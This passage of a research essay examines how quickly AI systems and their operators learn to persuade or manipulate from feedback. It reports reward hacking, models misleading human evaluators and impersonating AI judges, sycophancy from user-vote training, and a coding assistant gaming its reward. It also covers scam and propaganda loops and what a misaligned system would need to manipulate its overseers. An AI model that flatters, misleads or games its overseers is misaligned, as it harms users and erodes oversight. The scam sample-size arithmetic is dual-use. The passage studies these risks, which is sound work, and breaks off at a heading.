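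The training data came from advertisers who had tried several texts while keeping the picture, title and intended audience the same. The researchers sorted these texts into pairs, each with one that had drawn more clicks per view and one that had drawn fewer, and trained a reward model to tell them apart. (They also tried predicting the click rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.) They then used reinforcement learning to train a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to maximise

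$$r(x, y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} - \alpha\,\text{length}(y)$$

where $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for rewriting the advertiser's text $x$ as $y$. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The last term penalises length, because the model tended to write ads that were too long. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the size of the two penalties. No term checks whether the ad is true.

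From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate a curated set of ads. Over the ten weeks, advertisers with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view, a rise from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. Judging by the reported standard error, the true gain could be between about 0.7% and 13%.

Better wording may not explain all of the gain. Advertisers with AdLlama created about the same number of ads but 18.5% more versions of the text. Meta's delivery software therefore had more versions to choose from, which could have raised the click rate even if the average text was no better.

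Jiang and colleagues describe the training as a single offline round. The reward model learned from old ads, and AdLlama's own results did not feed back into it. The test therefore compares a model that had learned from clicks with one that hadn't. It can't show how fast AdLlama would improve if Meta kept retraining it on its own results.

Legitimate advertising isn't manipulation in itself, and an ad may get more clicks because it has become more useful. But the researchers measured clicks, views and the number of ads and texts, and didn't measure whether the ads were honest. In El and Zou's simulated markets, training usually made misleading messages somewhat more common. On Facebook, an advertiser had to select each text before users saw it, so at least one person had a chance to reject a false claim.

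### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

Two years earlier, Chai Research had published results much closer to a learning curve. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) studied the company's app, where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. The company wanted people to talk longer and come back.

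The models are primitive by today's standards. A chatbot with 6 billion weights wrote four possible replies, and a much smaller reward model picked the one to send. The reward model had learned from what users did after earlier replies, such as whether they answered or pressed a button to get a different reply.

The researchers trained versions of the reward model on between 62,000 and 24 million chatbot replies and tested them on live users. Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in average conversation length, with no sign of levelling off. With all 24 million replies, conversations were about 50% longer than without a reward model, although about 14 points of that came from letting the reward model read more of the conversation.

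A researcher who has to pay participants would soon be unable to collect ten times as much data for each further step, but Chai had 50 million records from ordinary use of the app. More feedback also helped more than a bigger reward model, since a tenfold increase in the model's size added only about 5 points. When the researchers attached the reward model to a chatbot with different training, it lengthened conversations by about as much as before.

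The choice of signal also mattered. The researchers gave each group of at least 10,000 new users a chatbot with one of three reward models, or with none, and followed the users for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
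| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most was the worst of the three at bringing people back, though the retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. A company that looked only at conversation length would have chosen that model and needed a month to discover its poor retention. Asking users for ratings helped less, partly because 84% of the ratings were already the maximum.

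Chai planned to alternate between retraining the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations, but these results come from separate rounds of training rather than a continuous loop.

Irvine and colleagues didn't examine how the winning replies kept people talking, and a longer conversation isn't evidence of manipulation. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment to a chatbot can grow while enjoyment falls, so a return visit doesn't show that someone is better off.

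### What scammers and propagandists record

Most of the public evidence on malicious use of audience feedback comes from AI companies, which publish reports on operations they have banned. The companies can read what an operator typed into their models, but they usually can't check what happened to the targets.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that had nearly all the parts of a closed feedback loop. The scammers, who were probably in Cambodia, bought social media ads for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. The ads led to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent each man to the messaging app Telegram with a tracking link and a promotional code, so the scammers could probably tell which ad or conversation had brought him in. Human staff then used ChatGPT to pressure him into making increasingly large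 payments.

The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports on each victim, with an estimate of how much they could extract in a final payment, which they called the "kill". They tracked the performance of the teams that found, received and supervised targets. OpenAI doesn't describe anyone changing the chatbot's script because of these figures, so the reports may have served only to manage the staff.

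Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI workflows sent phishing emails and monitored for successful break-ins. A person intervened mainly to refine their instructions. That person may have based the refinements on which emails had worked, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

The same group did run a complete closed loop, but its target was software. AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware, rewrote it if so, and were to repeat this until nothing detected it. Software is much easier to learn from than a person, because each check gave a clear result and the group could run as many as it liked. Someone who sees through a phishing email usually doesn't reply, which looks the same to the sender as never having opened it.

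Influence operations mostly measure attention. A company in Istanbul used Claude to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics with about a thousand fake accounts on X. The platform's dashboards tracked likes and views, but users could also set how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for a million. A program that learned from those totals would be learning partly from the platform's own fake accounts.

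Another operation, which Anthropic links to the Iranian opposition group MEK, used an AI agent with long-term memory files. The operation's staff updated the files with banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. The agent also read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied the activist's style and held live political conversations with the activist's contacts. The operation used memory and personalisation, but Anthropic doesn't mention any record of which arguments had changed someone's mind.

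Even accurate view counts can mislead an operator about which texts are effective. OpenAI found that some posts from a single AI-generated batch had tens of thousands of views while others had almost none, and it thinks the accounts' popularity mattered more than the text. A program that ranked the posts by views would have learned to imitate whatever the popular accounts happened to publish. An operator could avoid this mistake by assigning texts to accounts at random.

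None of this rules out malicious learning. Anthropic says it selects its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and an operator could compare results in a spreadsheet that no AI company sees.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView publicly acknowledge replies that have changed their minds, which makes changes of opinion unusually easy to count. Researchers at the University of Zurich used GPT-4o there without telling the forum's users. Their anonymous accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought.

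In a similar earlier test, OpenAI paid contractors to rate GPT-4o's written arguments, and the model scored at about the 78th percentile. The difference between this and the Zurich figure isn't evidence of learning, because the Zurich figure depends on real changes of mind, while OpenAI's depends on contractors' opinions of the writing. The Zurich figure also measures only the accounts' overall success. Finding out whether they learned from outcomes would require comparing their early and late replies and knowing whether the researchers had changed the system in between.

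The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The people they argued with had not agreed to take part in an experiment and had no way to know that the experiences were invented. The researchers abandoned their study after a backlash.

Linch calls the experiment unethical but considers it more realistic for that reason, because people who use AI maliciously won't follow research ethics either. This seems right about the experiment's use of lies. The forum is less typical, because its users invite others to change their minds and say publicly when someone succeeds. A malicious operator could collect those acknowledgements for free, but very few places online provide anything like them.

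### What would limit a malicious loop

How fast a fraudster could learn depends first on how many people each version of a message reaches and what the fraudster can observe about them. Suppose a new script is 20% better than the old one at every stage of a scam. By the standard sample-size formula, this is how many people would have to receive each script before the difference became reasonably clear:

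| Signal | Old script | New script | People needed per script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on a link | 10% | 12% | about 3,800 |
| Replies | 2% | 2.4% | about 21,000 |
| Payments | 0.1% | 0.12% | about 431,000 |

A payment is the clearest sign that a scam has worked, but it is also the rarest. Comparing scripts by clicks would take less than a hundredth as many people, but the winner might be a script that attracts curious people who never pay. Meta made the same compromise, and its researchers describe clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare and noisy to train on easily.

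The payment comparison would take about 950 paying victims in total. OpenAI thinks the dating scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. At 300 a month, its operators would need about three months to confirm a 20% improvement. Detecting a doubled payment rate would take only about 70 payments, or roughly a week. Even a modest criminal operation could therefore find large improvements quickly, but it might end before it could confirm small improvements.

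Delayed feedback slows learning even when there are plenty of targets. In the dating scam, the final demand came only after a series of smaller payments. A scammer who judged scripts by the first payment would get feedback sooner, but might end up with a script that attracts people who have little money to lose.

Propagandists have a harder problem because a changed opinion usually leaves no record. They could survey their targets, but that would cost money and might expose the operation. Likes and shares are easy to collect, but many may come from people who already agreed.

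Each attempt also costs money, mostly to reach people. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Suppose one script persuades 5% of the people it reaches and another persuades 6%. A test to tell them apart would need about 8,150 people per script and would persuade about 900 people in total. At $48 to $75 per person persuaded, the test would cost roughly $43,000 to $67,000, plus the cost of measuring opinions. A political party could afford that many times over, but someone working alone probably couldn't. Criminals who send messages from stolen accounts may pay far less.

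Detection can end an experiment before it produces a result. If one message in 10,000 led a platform to ban the sender, a fraudster comparing two scripts by their replies would lose about four accounts during the comparison. Losing them would be a nuisance but not necessarily a serious obstacle. Anthropic describes a propagandist in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A banned sender can also keep a list of successful scripts, and a reward model like Chai's can work with a different chatbot.

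Bans probably do more damage when they make the operator lose an audience. The Malaysian platform had to spend time making each fake account look genuine before using it, so it lost that time whenever it lost an account.

### Laboratory results and visible effects

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI has had no visible effect on politics so far, even if it can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the American midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans did about 90% of this spending, so they should have beaten their polls if the ads had worked. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

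That argument is fairly weak, because many things can move an election and Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. Tadepalli's figures on chatbots are more informative. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% responded, and between 10% and 20% of those who responded kept chatting for an hour or more.

A response rate that low would slow learning but not prevent it. If the campaign texted 100,000 voters, it would have 1,700 conversations. With a standard deviation of 15 points, that is about enough to detect a 2-point difference between two scripts, if the campaign also measured the voters' opinions.

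Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. In 2026 Anthropic gave several operations a 3. It said a higher score for one of them would have required evidence of broad public attention or policy impact, which it couldn't confirm.

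Tadepalli thinks experiments make persuasion too easy because participants have agreed to pay attention to long, detailed messages. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, likewise thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, fits this explanation.

Linch draws a less sweeping conclusion, placing current AI between an average person and an average professional across all forms of influence. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, but also thinks that experiments may understate what the models can do, because practical and ethical limits keep researchers from drawing out their full ability.

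The usual reply to the sceptics is that successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect. AI companies can report only the operations they catch, which may be clumsier than the ones they miss. People persuaded by a fake account are likely to think they reached the opinion themselves. DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether these campaigns change public opinion is still an open question.

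Critics may also be looking for the wrong effect. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce an interview with two Clemson University researchers who studied a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. The Clemson team followed the campaign's fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social media and into Google searches. According to the introduction, Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe, but instead what they talk about. An opinion poll could miss that effect entirely. Aiming for it would also make it easier for the operator to learn what works, because people's searches and posts are much simpler to count than their changes of mind.

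The reply can be taken too far, since it could explain away any lack of evidence. A ten-point swing in a national election would be hard to hide, whoever caused it, but a half-point shift could easily go unnoticed, as could a scam whose victims are too ashamed to report it.

Both sides are mostly arguing about how large the effects are now. Small effects today don't imply slow learning, because an operation may have had few results to learn from or may never have used the ones it had. According to the researchers' fitted line, Chai's reward model lengthened conversations by only about 4% when trained on 62,000 replies. A test at that point would have given little reason to expect the much larger effect the model had when trained on 24 million.

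## When the target is the person who evaluates the system

A developer who trains a model on evaluators' ratings also builds a closed loop, in which the targets are the model's overseers and every attempt to manipulate them gets a score.

The loop reinforces whatever wins approval, including answers that mislead the evaluator. Suppose a share $c$ of a model's answers are correct, and the evaluator approves correct answers at a rate $t$ and wrong ones at a rate $f$. The overall approval rate is

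$$A = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

If half of a model's answers are correct, and the evaluator approves 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, the approval rate is 65%. The rate rises to 70% if the model gets 60% of its answers right, but also if its accuracy stays the same and its wrong answers become convincing enough for the evaluator to approve half of them. Both changes increase the reward equally, so training favours whichever is easier to find, and the model can learn to mislead the evaluator without any intention to do so.

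### Learning from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this in four settings with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and rated the conversations. The researchers counted very good ratings as a thumbs-up and very bad ones as a thumbs-down. They retrained the model on these votes, collected new conversations with it and repeated the cycle.

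| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a ticket | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | Say the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice | Trying it and having a good time | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

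Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, describe each round as sampling 160 conversations and training on the ten best and ten worst. A few rounds would then be several hundred conversations, far fewer than most of the persuaders trained in simulation needed.

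In those runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy chats more realistic by giving only some users profiles that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The others seemed independent and gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else suitable advice. It also did this when the profiles didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

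Targeting like this is easy to miss. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the model gives harmful advice to all of them, someone who reads 50 random transcripts still has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Existing tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, didn't help much either. The trained models often scored about the same as before training, and with 2% of users vulnerable there was no difference.

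The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats but improved the model's test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They then had GPT-4o mini remove conversations it considered harmful before each round of training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and more often talked people out of the trip, which is harder to recognise as manipulation. In the therapy and political settings, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

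When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer, but a monitor looking for stated bad intentions would have found few.

The researchers told the simulated users what to like, so the experiment shows how such feedback affects training, but not how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting with risky choices was unrealistic. The conversations had only one or two replies from the model because training on longer ones was too unstable.

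### Evaluators who got worse

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on real evaluators. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the models' work before and after training, with more money for correct judgements. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten minutes per program.

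The researchers trained the reading model with one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers, and the other on the general preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

| Training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
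|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers themselves were barely more accurate than before. In the first comparison, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than random guessing. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. The reading model had become better at supporting wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and many of the wrong programs passed every test the students wrote.

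When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actually being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This is good evidence that the flawed reward signal, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. But the study compared only two points in training and used small models and evaluators who had little time.

Developers also use AI models as judges, which makes feedback even cheaper. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker judge model accepted its answer. They used the correct answers only to check progress. The model's accuracy rose and then fell, while the judge accepted more and more of its answers.

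The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its answers contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Few other studies measure so directly how fast a model learns to manipulate an overseer. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to very short replies, the model learned to fool it sooner.

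### Approval from real users

Companies have also trained assistants on the reactions of ordinary users. Meta lets people react to its assistant's replies with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the assistant, each on at least a million user messages.

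A small weight on hearts raised their frequency by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The version trained with the larger weight was more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of its replies containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it repeatedly said goodbye to people who weren't leaving. It learned this because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one.

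The result shows that a model can learn to exploit a real audience's habits even when its developer also rewards helpfulness, though an extra goodbye harmed nobody and calling it manipulation is a stretch. Learning this took a lot of data. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the 100,000 hearts in the training set represent roughly 100 million messages.

OpenAI had a more serious failure in 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been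 keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. This repeated the weakness in the training, because users' approval won't reveal whether a model has learned to please them at their own expense.

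By Sunday, April 27, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants liked a warm chatbot most on the first day, which suggests that short-term feedback may overstate how much people will like a model later.

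OpenAI's account can't show how much the votes contributed, because the update changed several things at once, including how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI also didn't report how the sycophancy grew during training, so there is no learning curve.

Some training loops now run much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding assistant on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At one point the assistant learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and corrected the reward.

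Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are hard to fool because they are trying to get something done. That is plausible for programmers, who find out fairly soon whether code works, but less convincing for someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job or a marriage.

### Learning from fewer judgements

How long overseers have to notice a problem depends partly on how many judgements a model needs to learn. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemma model with 9 billion weights on judgements of which of two answers was better. They report that with fewer than 20,000 judgements, their new method matched a standard one that had used 200,000.

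The standard method collects every choice before training begins, so evaluators only see answers from the original model. The new method updates the model after every 64 choices. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and 100 small networks predict which answer in each possible pair an evaluator would prefer. The program sends an evaluator the pair where the predictions differ most, because that choice will provide the most information.

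A reward model simulated these choices in place of a person, and it also scored the results. It was built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The study therefore shows how fast the method learns one simulator's preferences. As in other studies with simulated people, learning from real evaluators would probably be slower, but part of the gain might still carry over, since both methods would face the same difficulties.

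Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain, with one million choices doing the work of a billion. They fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to each method's results, where $w$ is how often the simulator prefers the trained model to the original after $n$ choices, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The projection extends the standard method's curve to a billion choices, 5,000 times beyond the data. The tenfold gain is a measurement, but the thousandfold one is closer to a guess.

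If the tenfold gain held for people, 100 evaluators who each compared 200 pairs a day could teach the model as much in one day as they used to in ten. The model would learn faster both what is useful to them and what fools them. The study didn't measure misleading answers, so it can't show whether the balance between the two would change.

For large consumer products, training and testing a new version could easily take longer than collecting the feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the withdrawn update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each sent only one message a week and reacted as rarely as Meta's users, they would produce 20,000 reactions in about seven hours, though a reaction to a single reply is less informative than a well-chosen comparison. Han and colleagues needed one to two days on 256 specialised processors to retrain their model.

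### What a misaligned system would need

These models had no hidden aims, as far as anyone knows. To get better at manipulating its overseers, a misaligned system would need feedback, variation in its behaviour and a way to carry lessons forward, much as a scammer who learns from results does.

| Condition | During training | In use, with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A score for each answer | The person's replies, though ratings usually go only to the developer |
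| Variation | Several different answers to the same question | Different replies to different people |
| Carrying lessons forward | Changes to the weights | None after the conversation ends, unless the system has a memory |

All three conditions normally hold in training, but variation can be scarce. Training can reinforce only behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and safety training makes harmful behaviour rare. Eshuijs and colleagues tested how much protection this gives by training 11 models on versions of three settings from Williams and colleagues. In the therapy chats, two models without safety training learned to exploit vulnerable users, while safety-trained models of the same size learned to do so only a little or not at all.

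The protection was unreliable, though. Larger models behaved better than smaller ones in the therapy chats but worse in the other two settings, where they were better at identifying which users wanted approval. In the therapy chats, one model with 4 billion weights showed no increase in harmful behaviour during the first half of its training. Then it rose sharply, past the level of the two smallest models. A researcher who had stopped halfway would have concluded that this model was safe. Its answers before training showed no sign of the problem either, and most existing safety tests didn't predict which models would become harmful.

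Training reinforces manipulation only if the manipulation raises the score, and this limit matters specifically for hidden aims. A system that wanted its overseers to give it more access to computers would not get better at asking unless such requests also earned approval. Kenton and colleagues found that the reward can even override a conflicting aim. They instructed a model to give wrong answers, but training taught it to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win the judge's approval. They consider this a fairly mild test, since an aim acquired in training might be harder to remove than an instruction. Skill at misleading people could also carry over from one purpose to another, much as Wei and colleagues' prosecutors went on to make more false claims in conversations about houses and diets.

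A system with fixed weights is less able to learn how to manipulate its overseers, unless it has a memory shared across conversations that records which arguments have worked on each overseer.

The developer can also unintentionally carry what worked on people into later versions of the model. Cursor uses each day's user reactions to train new weights, and OpenAI released the GPT-4o update partly because trial users had liked it, which is a crude form of selection. When a developer updates a model often, its weights stay fixed only for the hours or weeks between updates.

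A misaligned system might learn faster than the models in these experiments if it deliberately tried different approaches on its overseers instead of varying its answers at random. None of them tested such a system, so how much faster it might learn is unknown.

### Replacing the evaluators

A developer can replace an evaluator, and a model that has learned that person's weaknesses might then have to start again, because evaluators differ. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will read its answer, so it can't adapt to that person as it can to a user.

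Some evidence suggests that changing the judge helps. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to argue for one answer to a question without an opponent. They compared how often different versions of the model convinced the judge used in training with how often they convinced a second judge not used in training. The correlation between the two rates was only 0.51, so some of what the model had learned worked mainly on the first judge.

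However, a large and varied group of evaluators also changes what a model learns. A trick that impresses some evaluators but annoys others earns little reward on average, so the model is more likely to learn tricks that work on nearly everyone. Variety should therefore slow the learning, but the tricks the model does learn are the most likely to work on replacement evaluators too.

Wen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their evaluators had given none of the feedback used in training, yet between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the task, made more mistakes with the trained model. Hiring more people like them can't fix blind spots that so many of them share. Replacing one AI judge with another may help even less, since the language models that judged Reddit arguments tended to make the same mistakes as one another.

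New evaluators are more useful if they have something the old ones lacked. Small groups of people with no time limit produced the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' reading questions. So people could answer these questions reliably, but not in three minutes when given a model's persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

### Training models to argue against each other

Another approach is *debate*, in which two models argue for different answers and the evaluator picks a winner. Exposing the other's false claims helps each model win, so training them to win might make the evaluator more accurate, even though both are learning to persuade.

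Arnesen and colleagues found that training a model to debate made the judge more accurate. Two copies of a small Llama model debated questions about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages they quoted. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on people's verdicts. During training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A model trained to argue alone also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

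After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the lone persuader seemed to quote less and mostly repeated itself. What the debaters learned also worked on the second judge, with a correlation of 0.98. Such transfer is to be expected, and is welcome, when persuasive skill comes from better evidence.

Rebuttals seem to have added little. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates, and 75% of the time when it read opposing arguments that two models wrote without seeing each other's. Most of the benefit probably came from reading both sides.

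Kenton and colleagues tested debate on their mathematics problems by adding a critic that earned more reward the less the judge believed the solver. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Slower training may partly explain why the judge stayed accurate for longer, because the researchers had cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the debates stable, but the solver's higher peak is harder to explain that way.

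The critic could also manipulate the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain subtle errors. With the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed and invented quotations, although letting the solver reply undid some of the harm. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach models to fool the judge unless developers restrict the players.

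*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate without any training on five combinations of models and tasks. Debate clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of simply repeating them. The judges in all three debate studies were language models, and human evaluators with three minutes per answer may not have time to check those claims.

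## How to design a study that measures learning speed

Researchers would need fairly ordinary tools and money to track a conversational AI persuader as it learns from real people over repeated rounds. It is harder to design the study so that only learning can explain a rise in the system's persuasiveness, and so that nobody is worse off if it does learn.

### Fixed, learning and shuffled persuaders

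A language model that keeps a file of lessons is probably the easiest adaptive persuader to study. It talks to one group of people (a *wave*), and the researchers then show it the messages it sent, marked with how far each person's view moved. The model rewrites its file and reads the new version before each conversation in the next wave. Researchers can read the file, and deleting it removes everything the model has learned. A model that learns through retraining might learn faster, so the result wouldn't be an upper limit on how quickly adaptive persuaders can learn.

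Some participants should talk to this learning persuader and others to a fixed one, which is the same model with its original instructions. The fixed persuader's effect should stay level from wave to wave. If it doesn't, something about the participants or the setting has changed.

But beating the fixed persuader wouldn't prove that the system learned anything from the results. The learning persuader also gets a longer prompt and a chance to reflect on its own messages, and either might help. A further group of participants (or *arm* of the study) should therefore talk to a persuader that gets the same kind of file, built from its own past messages, but in which the researchers have randomly swapped the results between conversations. Any lead the learning persuader has over the one with swapped results comes from the results themselves.

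The persuader that receives shuffled feedback may well improve too. *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes a method that gives a language model written feedback on its earlier attempts at a question. The model improved less with false feedback than with ordinary feedback, but it still did better than without the method. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of flawed training signals, reports a similar effect in retraining, where random rewards raised one mathematics model's score on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Without that comparison, a researcher would have credited all 29.1 points to the rewards being correct.

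Those gains largely vanished on a newer test and with other families of models, and researchers still disagree about the cause. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) argues that random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has but doesn't fully use. Persuasion could easily be one of them, since language models are trained on a great deal of text about how to persuade people.

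Swapping the results doesn't remove all the feedback. If the file contains a target's reply such as "all right, you've convinced me", the model can infer that the conversation went well, whatever score comes with it. Both files should therefore leave out the targets' replies. The persuader's own messages may also reveal the outcome, for example by thanking a person for agreeing. Any such leak would help the persuader with shuffled results, so the study would underestimate how useful the real results were.

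### The participants and their task

Every wave needs new people, because returning targets may have grown wary, and this could hide a real improvement in the persuader. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counts about 102,000 active workers in the United States on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. Finding new people is feasible, since a study of 5,400 people would use about 5% of these workers.

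Software should randomly assign each person to an arm, and all three arms should run in every wave. Otherwise, differences between waves could be mistaken for differences between arms. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem in drug trials that add a new treatment partway through and compare it with patients who joined earlier. If the patients or their care have changed in the meantime, the comparison can be biased. A statistical model can correct for the change if it affects every group equally, but otherwise the correction may produce too many false positives.

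The task should be harmless and have a right answer, so that researchers can tell good advice from bad. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) assigned people values, such as liking safety and disliking fast development, and had them choose between invented proposals. The right answer for each person was the proposal that fitted their assigned values, and nobody's real opinions were at stake.

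A study of learning could do something similar with money. Participants would choose between two invented savings accounts for a fictional saver who wants low fees and easy access. Anyone who reads the accompanying fact sheet carefully can see that one account is better. Software picks at random which account the persuader promotes. Participants rate both accounts from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, then split a £1 bonus between them, believing that the better account will pay more. Afterwards the researchers pay everyone the highest possible amount, so nobody loses money by being misled.

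If the persuader improves only when it promotes the better account, it has learned to give good advice more convincingly. If it also improves at promoting the worse one, what it learned is leading people to make worse choices. The investment task used by Akbulut and colleagues couldn't separate these cases as cleanly, because participants chose between a stable fund and a riskier one with higher potential returns, and either could be sensible.

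The last step is to compare the learning persuader's first and last versions on a different population, perhaps in another country. With 300 people per version and a standard deviation of 15 points, this test could detect a difference of about 3.4 points. It would show whether what the persuader learned also works on people unlike those it learned from.

### Deception, pressure and targeting

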